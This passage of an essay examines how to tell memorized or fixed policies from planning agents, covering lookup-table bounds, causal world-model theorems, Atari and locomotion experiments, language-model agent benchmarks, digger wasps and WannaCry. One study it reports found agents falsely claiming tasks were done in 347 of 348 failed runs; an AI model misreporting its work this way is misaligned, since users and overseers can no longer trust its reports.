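| Marks the system can read | Information | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Doors 11 to 20 | 10 bits | 1.01 bits |
| Doors 1 to 10 | 10 bits | 11.0 bits |
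| Doors 2 to 20 | 19 bits | 10.0 bits |
| All | 20 bits | 20 bits |

The marks for the last ten doors barely help by themselves, since the system seldom gets that far. But the mark for door 1 raises the average from 10 bits to 20 if the system already has the other nineteen. So a low score is poor evidence that a system lacks information, and a single observation may raise the score a lot.

If the wiring never changes, the recording is at no disadvantage under the bound. The wiring has only one possible value, so its entropy is 0 and measuring it gives no information. Whoever made the recording needed 20 bits of information about the wiring, but the bound counts only what a controller learns about a state that is still uncertain. The bound also can't distinguish the history table from the planner, because their lever choices carry the same 20 bits about the wiring.

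### The minimum size of a table

The history table and the planner differ in size, and *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* uses this difference as a test. It defines a lookup table as a program that stores a representation of each input with its output and searches the list for the right entry. The test depends on how short such a program can be.

A table with k input–output pairs has N = 2k cells. To save space, a programmer can replace every distinct string with a codeword and give the shortest codewords to the strings that appear most often. If string i appears n_i times and its codeword has l_i bits, the table takes up Σ n_i l_i bits. The codewords can't all be short, because the program has to be able to tell where one ends and the next begins. This requires them to satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality, Σ 2^(−l_i) ≤ 1. The total is smallest when l_i = log2(N/n_i), so the table needs at least

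Σ n_i log2(N/n_i)

bits. If no string appears twice, every n_i is 1 and the minimum is 2k × log2(2k). For 1,000 distinct pairs this is 2,000 × log2(2,000), or about 21,900 bits. The search and decoding programs would add to that. If a program of 20,000 bits gives all 1,000 correct answers, it is therefore not a lookup table in this sense, although it may still go wrong on other inputs. Inputs with many different outputs make the best test, since a table can store repeated outputs cheaply.

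In the corridor, the history table has 20,971,520 entries for undisturbed runs. Each sequence of observations appears once, and "left" and "right" each fill half of the output cells, so the table needs at least about 573 million bits. A program of a few thousand bits that gets through under every wiring therefore cannot be such a table. The history table and the planner look the same to an observer in working corridors, but measuring the size of their programs distinguishes them.

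The figure depends on the definition, however. A table that keeps its outputs in a fixed order doesn't have to store its inputs, because the program can find an entry by counting. In that form the history table needs only one bit per entry, or about 21 million bits in total. One commenter suggested that the number of distinct outputs would give a more robust bound, and the author agreed. By that standard the corridor rules out almost nothing, since there are only two outputs. In fact, a program that first finds the mark for the current door needs a table with just two rows, one pairing a left mark with the left lever and the other pairing a right mark with the right lever.

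Another commenter objected that such hybrids make the distinction arbitrary, because programs form a spectrum from pure storage to pure computation. The author accepted the spectrum but thinks tables are still structurally different, because they have a separate row for every input. If a program divides x by N and looks up only the remainder, many inputs share a row, and the program does some of the computing itself. A third commenter saw little reason to care about the distinction, arguing that calculating a function is only a very good way to compress its table. The author answered that a finite table eventually runs out of entries and then behaves differently from a real calculation, so knowing which one a system contains helps predict its behaviour on inputs beyond the table.

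This answer is right for tasks with no limit on the number of inputs, but a complete table for 20 doors has an entry for every input. Ruling out a large table also doesn't show that a policy searches or has a map, since the two-row program works under every wiring without doing either. In a single corridor with fixed wiring, the bound rules nothing out, because a recording takes up 20 bits and any planner would be longer.

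### Environments that keep growing

Finite tables run out of entries, which makes it possible to prove a theorem about their performance. The setting is a series of finite environments, each containing the one before and each with a finite set of goals. A policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its success probabilities over all starting states and goals. Its robustness is the rate at which this sum grows as the environment gets larger. A lookup-table policy lists actions for finitely many inputs and takes the same default action for every other input.

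A lookup-table policy's list covers only finitely many combinations of starting state and goal, so it can add only a fixed amount to the total. For every other combination, the policy takes its default action. It is therefore no more robust than always taking that action, so a policy that is more robust than every default policy can't be a lookup table.

Corridors of 1 to n doors can be wired in a total of 2 + 4 + … + 2^n = 2^(n+1) − 2 ways. Always pulling the marked lever succeeds under all of these wirings, while always pulling the left lever succeeds under only n, one for each length. With n = 20, the totals are 2,097,150 and 20. A complete table for corridors of up to 20 doors matches the larger total up to n = 20, but if its default is the left lever, it gains only one success for each further length.

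The theorem also implies that a finite automaton running a policy that is not a lookup table must have at least two loops that lead to different actions. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and reads its input one symbol at a time. The policy gives each of at least two actions for infinitely many inputs, and a machine with finitely many states can do this only by going round loops. This requirement is very modest. If every door repeats its own mark, a machine that remembers only the last mark it read and pulls the matching lever already has the two loops.

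The fixed policy fails here because the environment grows while the table stays the same size. In any one finite environment, a large enough table can get arbitrarily close to the best possible performance, so no level of success there implies any structure.

### Causal models from robust policies

Richens and Everitt (2024) argue in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, proves only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. People often take the theorem to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, but the function could give the same action in every state, and that fixed action would then count as a model.

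Richens and Everitt require an agent to succeed after its environment changes. The agent observes some variables and makes one decision. An intervention changes a variable, for example by fixing its value, and the agent knows which intervention is in force. It may face a mixture, in which each of several interventions happens with a known probability. If the agent has the best policy for every mixture, its policies together determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. The result holds for all but a negligible set of finely tuned environments.

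The method is to find the point at which the best action changes. Suppose a mouse doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. An experimenter announces that she will move the cheese to the left with probability m and otherwise leave it where it is. The cheese is then on the right with probability 0.9 × (1 − m), so an optimal mouse switches from right to left when m passes 4/9. Someone who didn't know the original probability could calculate it from the switching point, because 1 / (2 × (1 − 4/9)) = 0.9.

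If the mouse is imperfect but its success rate is always within 0.02 of the best possible, it may switch a little early or late, and the estimate will be somewhere between 0.88 and 0.92. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small regret, the error grows in proportion to the regret, though weak causal links may become impossible to detect. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after any such intervention.

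A mouse hardwired to go right does so wherever the cheese is, so we can't infer anything about the cheese from its policy. The theorem does not cover this mouse, because its regret is large when the cheese is usually on the left. Richens and Everitt also have to assume that some change in the environment alters the best policy, because otherwise a single fixed policy could be optimal everywhere without a model. In the original environment, the hardwired mouse has no regret, so we can't infer from a mouse's success there whether it contains a model.

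A complete history table satisfies the theorem's conditions if it has a good action for every announced intervention. There are infinitely many mixtures, but a finite table can round them if some regret is acceptable. Its entries then hold all the information in an approximate causal model, even though the system only looks them up. Richens and Everitt call such a policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. The term is accurate because their proof places no condition on how the system stores or uses the information.

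The theorem also requires that the decision not influence the utility by changing the environment. A mouse on ice violates this requirement because its choice affects its position. The corridor satisfies it only if the whole series of 20 levers counts as one decision, which is then compared with the wiring. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to remove the requirement. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, judging by its title, obtains the result "even under mediation".

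### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, leave the environment unchanged and vary the goal instead. Their agent is a policy that receives a goal as well as the history so far. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent is competent if, for every goal of this kind, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can query its policy can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

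√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimate comes from the agent's choices between two targets. Suppose a mouse on ice can always return to the middle square, and when it tries to go right, it gets there with probability 0.75. The experimenter asks it to try 100 times and lets it choose its target, either arriving at most r times or arriving more than r times. For small r the mouse should choose "more than r", and from r = 75 it should choose "at most r". The experimenter can therefore estimate the probability from the value of r at which the mouse switches.

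A transition probability P can be estimated accurately even from a less capable agent's policy if the agent's goals are long enough. For P = 0.75, the error is at most 0.061 for an optimal agent with goals of 101 subgoals. It is below 0.01 for an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, if its goals have 10,001 subgoals. But Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that if every goal concerns only the next state, nothing can be learned from the policy about the probabilities, because the agent has to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

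Experiments tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the longest goal the agent could handle with low average regret. This is some evidence that the method also works on imperfect agents, although the environment was tiny.

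The theorem excludes a recording because it requires a system that can achieve a variety of goals. A recording asked to stop at door 12 carries on to the far end, and so does the position table. The corridor also breaks the assumption that every state can be reached from every other, because a wrong lever ends the attempt for good. The theorem would cover a corridor in which wrong levers and the far end both led back to door 1, but even there it would imply nothing about a system with a single built-in goal, however reliably that system succeeded.

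Learning to pursue new goals requires less knowledge than coping with new environments. For example, if two variables change together at each step, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know this to predict what happens when someone intervenes on one of them.

Richens and colleagues note that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A table with a good entry for every history and every goal would encode the model just as well. So the two world-model theorems answer only part of Garrabrant's question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He described such an architecture as including a model of the world, a goal and a search, and the theorems show only that a competent policy contains the information in the model.

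## Experiments with memorized and open-loop policies

Researchers have built real systems that work much like the invented recording in the corridor, scored them and then changed their surroundings. Atari games make this easy because the Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, and the Arcade Learning Environment, a benchmark in which programs play dozens of its games, was originally just as predictable. In almost every game, play began in the same state and a given sequence of moves always had the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues warned that a program could earn a high score by memorizing one good sequence of moves and ignoring the screen.

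### The Brute and sticky actions

A program called the Brute exploits determinism in games. It keeps a tree of the histories (moves and screens) it has been through, along with the rewards that followed. In a deterministic game, one try is enough to find out what a move leads to after a given history. The Brute works backwards through the tree to find the best sequence so far and replays it, occasionally making a random move to look for a better one.

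Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning methods that choose moves from what is on the screen. DQN trains a neural network on the pixels, and Sarsa(λ) learns weights for hand-designed features of the image. Each method played five games for 50 million frames, and its score is the average over the last 100 rounds. The researchers then repeated the experiment with sticky actions, meaning that at every time step the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous move instead of using the new one.

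| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ) | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute had the best score in Asterix and Space Invaders and the worst in the other three games. In an earlier paper that evaluated the programs differently, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 62% of its score in all five games, while Sarsa(λ) lost at most about 20% in any game and DQN at most about 11%.

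The Brute trained for 50 million frames with sticky actions, so its poor results in the table probably come from the way it stores what it learns, not from replaying a recording in a changed game. Its tree is a history table with most of its entries missing, and random repeats keep producing histories that it doesn't contain. If a sequence switches from one move to another 50 times, the chance that every switch takes effect on time is 0.75^50, or less than one in a million. A position table would be affected much less, because different histories can lead to the same screen.

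Hausknecht and Stone ran a similar test in 2015 on 61 games, with two versions of a program that evolves its players. Machado and colleagues report that the version that memorized moves did significantly worse under several kinds of mild randomness. The version trained with some randomness was more robust, but it did worse than the memorizing version when the games were deterministic.

Other researchers had tried to discourage memorization by varying only the start of the game, with a random number of idle moves or with positions taken from human play. The rest of the game is still deterministic, so a program can memorize one sequence for each starting position. Machado and colleagues also considered replacing some moves with random ones, but this can hurt good players too. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong move near the edge can lose a life. Sticky actions only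 repeat the player's previous move, so a careful player can stop moving before it reaches the edge.

A disturbance can distinguish a recording from a planner only if it is possible to recover from it. Sticky levers would therefore be a useless test in the corridor of 20 doors. The first wrong lever ends the attempt for both the planner and the recording, so all four systems would reach the end about 8% of the time, averaged over all wirings.

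Machado and colleagues added sticky actions to a new version of the benchmark and proposed them as the standard for training and evaluation. They also published new reference scores for 60 games with a repeat probability of 25%.

### Walking without feedback

Playing back movements works much better for walking. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, made simulated robots walk and swim by moving each joint back and forth in a fixed rhythm. The desired position of a joint at time t is

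q(t) = a · sin(θ(t) + φ) + b,

where a is the size of the swing, b its centre and φ the joint's place in the rhythm. The phase θ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is not. A search procedure tries out values for these numbers and keeps those that work. Since nothing in the formula depends on the robot's state, a computer can calculate every desired position before the robot moves.

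Raffin and colleagues compared these rhythms with three deep reinforcement-learning methods (SAC, PPO and DDPG) and with ARS, a simpler method that trains linear policies. They trained each for one million steps.

| Task | Open loop | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,400 | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 |
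| Swimmer | 356 | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 |

SAC scored far higher than the fixed rhythms in four of the five tasks, but the rhythms were competitive with the other methods overall and used about 800 times fewer parameters than PPO. For the swimmer, two sine waves at 0.62 cycles per second outscored every other method. The paper gives PPO the same score and margin of error for the hopper and the walker, so one of the two entries may be a copying mistake.

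The researchers then tested the trained systems with one sensor's reading made noisy, fixed at zero, or fixed at a large constant value. SAC's performance fell quickly, and the other learned controllers also got worse. The open-loop rhythms were unaffected because they don't use sensors. When SAC was trained with noise on that sensor, it performed much better, apparently because it had learned to ignore a reading it didn't need.

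Open-loop scores fell when Raffin and colleagues applied a force of 5 newtons in random directions about 50 times per run. They accept that a robot controlled this way can't get up after a fall and that feedback becomes essential when conditions change.

The most surprising result came from a real cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints. Both policies were trained only in a simulation that modelled the springs but not the motors.

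| | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Open loop | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

Moving from the simulation to the robot changes the rules, since the same commands lead to different movements. Both policies were frozen, so neither adapted. The open-loop policy kept 65% of its speed because its smooth commands still worked fairly well on the robot, whereas SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked only in the simulation. The comparison put SAC at a disadvantage because Raffin and colleagues deliberately did not vary the simulation during training, which is the usual remedy.

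Whether the rhythms are "open-loop" depends on whether the joint controller counts as part of the policy. This standard controller measures the joints' positions to work out the forces needed to reach the desired ones. Raffin and colleagues count it as part of the environment, as is common in robotics. If it counts as part of the policy, the policy gets feedback about the joints, but not about whether the robot is upright or moving forward. The researchers think more sine waves could perhaps replace the controller, but they did not try it. Part of the success may also come from the robot's mechanics. A springy body that settles back into its rhythm would be another environment in which many states lead to the same outcome.

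### Editing a game after training

DQN's good scores with sticky actions suggest that it had learned more than a sequence of moves. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested a later version of DQN more directly by editing the game Amidar after training. Amidar is similar to Pac-Man. The player earns points by running along every line segment of a grid while avoiding five enemies. The researchers wrote their own copy of the game so they could change one thing at a time.

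They made five kinds of edit before play began: removing one to four enemies, moving one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, adding a line segment, marking one to four segments as already filled, or starting the player somewhere else. The network could not have met any of these situations in training, but the rules for moving and scoring stayed the same. The edits therefore mostly test how the network handles disturbances, although an added segment also allows new moves.

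In one example, filling a single segment cut the network's reward to about a tenth, even though this put the player closer to finishing the level. After edits to the filled segments or the starting position, the player mostly stood still and often hadn't covered a single segment by the time the game ended. The network also consistently overestimated how many points it would get from edited positions.

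To test whether the edited games were simply harder, Witty and colleagues trained a separate network on each kind of edit. In four cases, the new networks reached between 74% and 94% of the original reward, so difficulty is a poor explanation for the original network's low scores on those edits. But a network trained with enemies removed reached only 14%. Something other than a failure to generalize must have been involved, so the original network's low score on that edit is weak evidence of such a failure.

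Starting each training round with 50 random moves made the training more varied and nearly doubled the network's reward in all the edited games. Longer training made the network slightly worse at handling edits, although its score in the ordinary game still rose.

Witty and colleagues also point out a problem with testing only positions that a system could reach in ordinary play. A system that learns a separate value for each state could visit every state during training and then do well in all of them, but most observers wouldn't say it generalizes. The same goes for the position table in the corridor, which has an entry for every door.

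The researchers tested a rule change in a separate experiment. The enemies normally follow a timetable, so they too replay a recording. The researchers replaced the timetable with a rule that makes each enemy respond to the track around it, then retrained part of each network for 25 million steps. The networks that had coped best with edited positions did not consistently do best under the new rule. Withstanding disturbances and relearning after a rule change seem to be different abilities, at least for these networks.

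### Language models and announced changes

Since 2025, researchers have run similar tests on language-model agents, which read a description of their situation and write their next action as text. Everitt and colleagues, who measure goal-directedness by comparing a model's performance with its capabilities, tested how models handle disturbances. Each model had to work out how to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and then build them. At each step, there was a 20% chance that a random action would replace the model's own and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear in the environment's status update. A stored sequence of ten moves would run without a replacement only 11% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two most goal-directed models, fell short of their capabilities mainly in tasks where they also had to measure the blocks, so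 the disturbances do not seem to have been their main problem.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from 2025, on mazes that ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from almost no walls to a dense labyrinth. The model saw a map of the whole maze before every step and had to take a shortest route to a goal. It took an optimal step 97.3% of the time in the smallest mazes and 78.7% of the time in the largest. Its steps were always optimal in mazes without inner walls, but 66.6% were optimal in the densest mazes.

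In the test more relevant to fixed policies, the researchers changed each maze without changing its difficulty. They reflected it, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. Replaying the moves recorded for the original maze would usually lead into a wall. In 300 pairs of mazes, none of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's success rate or the accuracy of its steps, and the measured effects were small.

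These are announced rule changes, because the walls determine where each move leads and the model is given the new map. The model therefore passes the same test as the history table and the planner in the corridor. But a complete table would be too large to build, because a 15 by 15 maze with a wall around it has 169 inner squares, which allow 2^169, or about 10^51, arrangements of walls.

Arghal and colleagues also looked for a map inside the model. They trained a small network to decode the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. It was right about 70% of the time but located the goal and the model's own position only roughly. On average, 58% of the steps that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct in the decoded maze. This is consistent with a system that plans with an imprecise map, but does not prove it. Replacing the activity in a single layer with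 activity from a different maze never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while replacing it in all layers always did.

The same model was less reliable when the maze contained an object that looked important. If a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model could see that there was no door, but it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong steps were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys matter.

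### Rules that change without notice

Unlike the four corridor systems, some language-model agents can, to a degree, discover an unannounced change by trial. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a series of decisions governed by a hidden rule. A model saw a case described by several numbers and chose one of four responses. It could also make up its own cases to learn the rule. Partway through, the researchers replaced one factor in the rule with another and reversed the effect of a second factor.

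On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67, GPT-6 Sol 62 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 53. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 8. When the rule stayed the same throughout, the average score was 6.2 points higher and DeepSeek's 14.7 points higher, while GPT-6 Sol's hardly changed.

The weakest models also gained less than a point when the rule stayed the same, but for a different reason. They had learned so little about the first rule that changing it barely affected their performance. A small drop after a rule change is therefore evidence of adaptation only if the system was doing well before. Wang and colleagues checked this by asking the models which factors mattered before and after the change. GPT-6 Sol's answers scored 48% for identifying what had changed, while Llama 3.1 8B's scored 6%.

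*EvoBelief* (2026) tests agents on series of 40 small grid puzzles in which a blue key opens the door for the first 20 and a green key for the rest, without any notice of the switch. An agent that keeps testing and revising its model of the puzzle solved 69.6% of the puzzles in new test series, while one whose model was frozen solved 1.3%. The switch explains little of this difference. Two of the three kinds of puzzle also had hidden conditions that the initial model didn't include, so the frozen agent rarely solved those even before the key changed. The result is good evidence that revising a wrong model improves performance, but we can infer little from it about what happens to a policy that used to be right.

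Over a longer series of tasks, agents often recover from a change in their environment. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) followed 20 models through 18 environments with up to 32 tasks each. Performance rose as the models gained experience, dropped when the environment changed, and then rose again. In the series of 24 tasks, the drops came at tasks 9 and 17. A single test immediately after a change would have measured the agents when they were performing worst. Some drops may have causes other than a failure to adapt to new rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) found that new layouts or characters can slow an agent's learning even if the rules are the same.

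### Old habits with changed tools

Of these experiments, the most informative about fixed policies gives the same model different histories. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a calendar, a task list and a mail program for language-model agents to operate. Each had two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar read a meeting's participants from a field called "attendees", and the other from a field called "guests". If an agent used the wrong name, the calendar accepted the request without an error and stored a meeting with no participants.

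Some agents completed a task on one version and then a similar task on either the same version or the other one. For comparison, others got only the second task. The experiment used six models. In some runs the documentation explained everything, and in others it left out what a number meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest.

| Documentation | No experience | Experience with the current version | Experience with the other version |
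|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |

The agents with outdated experience did far worse than those with none. Part of the 63% is luck, since agents without experience guessed, and some guesses matched the version in use. They were right every time when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0. With complete documentation, the experienced agents did not need to guess, yet many still wrote "attendees", as they had before, when the description in front of them listed "guests". In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent reported that the task was done.

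Xu and colleagues tracked the agents' first request as well as their success, so their experiment comes closer than most to the causal agent test, which checks whether the policy changes. When the documentation was incomplete, every first request after a change used the old meaning, so in this respect the agents behaved exactly like the recording.

But the agents with outdated experience behaved like a fixed policy only in repeating the old format. In another set of runs, the second task depended on information from the first, such as who belonged to a review panel. These agents still put the right content into their first request 95–100% of the time, so they were responding to the new task. The same models also used the new format when they had no earlier task to copy. A failed test therefore shows that a system did not respond to one particular change, given the information and history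 it had. It doesn't show that the system's policy is fixed in general, since a mouse that ignores a change in the ice may still relearn when someone moves the cheese.

How the agents learned of a change also mattered. With complete documentation, 46% succeeded after a change without any help. Announcing that the service had been updated raised this only to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised it to 99% when placed next to the request, but lowered it to 29% when placed in the general instructions at the start, where the agents followed it for the first task and then stopped. The same agents would therefore seem to hardly adapt if tested with only the announcement, but to adapt almost perfectly if tested with the instruction next to the request.

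More practice made the habit stronger. After one earlier task, 46% of agents succeeded on the changed version, and after ten only 26% did. Agents that checked what the service had stored nearly always noticed the mistake and corrected it. When Xu and colleagues told all agents to check, success rose to 91% with complete documentation and 69% without it. The agents still made the old request first, and checking more than doubled the number of model calls.

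The services were small and artificial, and each changed in only one detail. Xu and colleagues mention another benchmark, MCPEvol-Bench, which alters 123 real tool servers and also shows lower success afterwards. Their own result also depended on who wrote the agent's history. When the researchers wrote the first task and included a step that checked the result, 88% of agents succeeded after the change, because the agents copied the check along with the outdated request.

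## Fixed routines in insects and malware

Philosophers of mind have long used digger wasps of the genus *Sphex* as a favourite example of a fixed routine. These wasps stock their burrows with paralysed crickets as food for their young. A wasp returning with a cricket leaves it at the entrance, goes into the burrow alone, then comes out and drags the cricket in. While one wasp was inside, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved her cricket a few inches away. She brought it back to the entrance and went in alone again, so he moved it again. Fabre wrote in 1879 that he did this forty times with the same wasp, and that she never took the cricket straight in.

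### How the wasp became famous

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces how this observation reached people who had never read Fabre. The engineer Wooldridge retold it without naming Fabre in a 1963 book about the brain, and compared the wasp's behaviour to computer subroutines. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge in his *Scientific American* column in 1982 and coined "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only looks intelligent. Daniel Dennett used the story for thirty years, most prominently in his 1984 book on free will, *Elbow Room*. He thought one of our main fears about free will is that we might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

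The popular version leaves out what Fabre did next. Every wasp he tested in that colony was just as stubborn, and he wondered whether the insects could learn anything, so he tried a second colony some distance away. After two or three repeats, the first wasp there seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in, and her neighbours eventually did the same. The next day, in a third place, the trick fooled the wasps every time. Fabre decided that most wasps were stubborn and the clever ones were an exception. This suited his belief that God had created each species with its behaviour, but three colonies are far too few to tell which kind is more common.

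Wooldridge left out a contrary result reported in the same paragraph of his probable source, a popular biology book of 1931. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham had tried the experiment on another species, and their wasp stopped making the extra visits after a few trials.

### What other wasps did

Researchers repeated Fabre's test, sometimes with caterpillars or grasshoppers instead of crickets, until at least 1985.

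| Researcher | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis*, three colonies | one wasp repeated the visit 40 times; wasps in one colony soon stopped |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | one *Sphex ichneumonea*, tested on three days | stopped after no more than 7 repeats each day |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | up to 20 repeats, then stopped |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | stopped after 3 or 4 repeats at most |
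| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times; 10 stopped earlier |

In the most careful study, Brockmann put the prey in 15 places around the entrance, up to 8 centimetres away, in random order. Of the nine wasps missing from the table, five gave up looking for their prey and four did not finish for other reasons. When she retested 14 wasps, four stayed in the loop to the end and five broke out of it. Her test stopped after 15 moves, so some of the 12 persistent wasps might have broken out later, as Baerends's wasps did.

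Keijzer concludes that endless repetition is not the standard result and that the popular story is misleadingly one-sided. That is fair, but some wasps do keep repeating the routine. In Brockmann's sample, slightly more wasps completed all 15 repeats than broke the loop.

### Repetition is not a recording

Even the wasp that repeated her visit forty times was responding to where the cricket was. Each time Fabre moved it, she looked for it, brought it back and started again from the entrance. A position table would do much the same if it stored "fetch it" for a cricket out of place and "inspect the burrow" for one that has just arrived. A recorded sequence of movements would have continued to the next one and dragged at a cricket that was no longer there. In Brockmann's study, the wasps that got through all 15 moves always took the prey in once they found it where they had left it.

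Fabre's wasp failed to respond to the pattern. As long as he sat there, she would lose the cricket every time she visited the burrow. His presence in effect changed the rules, and the best response was to skip the visit, provided it had no other use.

The repeated burrow visit often has other uses. Teschner noticed that many *Ammophila sabulosa* turn round inside the burrow, so they come out head first and can grab the caterpillar. To skip the visit, these wasps would have to learn to turn at the entrance instead. He also pointed out that parasites are common, which may be a reason to check the burrow again. Brockmann thought the repeated visits were almost certainly an adaptive response to prey that easily gets stuck in the nest. Each repeat takes little effort when the prey is only a few centimetres away, so a wasp that could weigh effort against benefit might go on inspecting for some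 time. A wasp that keeps to her routine may have no reason to change it, like the mouse on the ice when the cheese was still on the right more often than not.

Breaking out of the loop is also only weak evidence that a wasp is an agent. Natural selection might have given her a stored rule such as "after several failed visits, take the prey straight in". She would then be doing something new under an old policy, as a history table does when it reaches an entry for an unusual sequence. The Peckhams' wasp made more repeats on the last day of testing than on the first, so there is no sign that she learned to skip the visit sooner. One of Teschner's wasps is better evidence of a new policy, though it is a single case. She was trying to get a caterpillar into a burrow on a steep sandy slope, and it slid away from her six times. The seventh time, she held it in the middle instead of at the front,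 dragged it to just above the opening, and braked it with her legs while she turned round.

The best evidence against the popular story that these wasps are rigid comes from how they feed their larvae. *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once and brings each larva fresh caterpillars over several days. Baerends and his future wife replaced natural nests with plaster ones so that they could count the caterpillars inside and change their number. They found that a wasp checks each nest without bringing food, and that what she finds there affects how many caterpillars she brings later that day and even the next. The same species repeated the burrow visit up to 20 times when Baerends moved its prey, as in Fabre's test, so whether it looks rigid or flexible depends on which behaviour is tested.

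Calling a behavior "non-adaptive" can therefore easily overstate the evidence. Fabre's test shows that some wasps do not respond to one kind of change within some number of trials. The philosophers Keijzer quotes treated this as a general fact about *Sphex*, and sometimes about insects.

Keijzer suggests two reasons why people kept telling the story. The first is that it suits both dualists, who use it to show that insects have only instinct and no mind, and materialists, who use it to argue that behaviour which looks intelligent can be mechanical, in people as in wasps. The second is that the experimenter appears to have complete control over the wasp. In a 2003 experiment by Barrett and Johnson, displays that normally looked alive to people stopped looking alive when the viewers could start them at will. Keijzer offers these reasons only as working ideas, but the second would explain why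 a dull result such as Brockmann's never caught on. NC State University's *Case Study*, an undated teaching page, still describes the behaviour as "highly rigid and stereotypic" and cites Fabre's experiment. The page also mentions that the wasp runs down into the shaft and turns around there, which is one reason the visit may be useful.

### WannaCry

Software is a clearer example of a fixed routine, because anyone with a copy of a program can read its instructions. On 12 May 2017, WannaCry, a worm that spreads by copying itself between computers, began locking machines around the world and demanding a ransom to unlock them. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

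Nobody had aimed the worm at hospitals in particular, but it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other local services for the National Health Service in England. It locked staff out of devices in 34 of those trusts and in 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true number was about 19,500. At least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled. Five trusts sent some emergency patients to other hospitals, and some staff could not pass on scans or test results. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, and the health service had not calculated the cost of the disruption when the auditors published their findings.

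The other 46 trusts did not report an infection. Some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution, and others depended on records or test results from an infected trust. So a good part of the disruption came from people reacting to the worm rather than from what it did to their machines.

The health department, NHS England and the National Crime Agency all told the National Audit Office that no NHS organisation paid the WannaCry ransom. If the worm's target was ransom money, it failed in every English hospital it reached, yet thousands of patients still lost their appointments. Scoring the worm by whether it reached that target would therefore not measure the harm it caused.

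### How one domain name stopped it

Before it locked a computer, each copy of the original worm tried to contact an unregistered internet domain. If it got no response, it went ahead. After a security researcher registered the domain on the evening of 12 May, copies that could reach it got a response and stopped.

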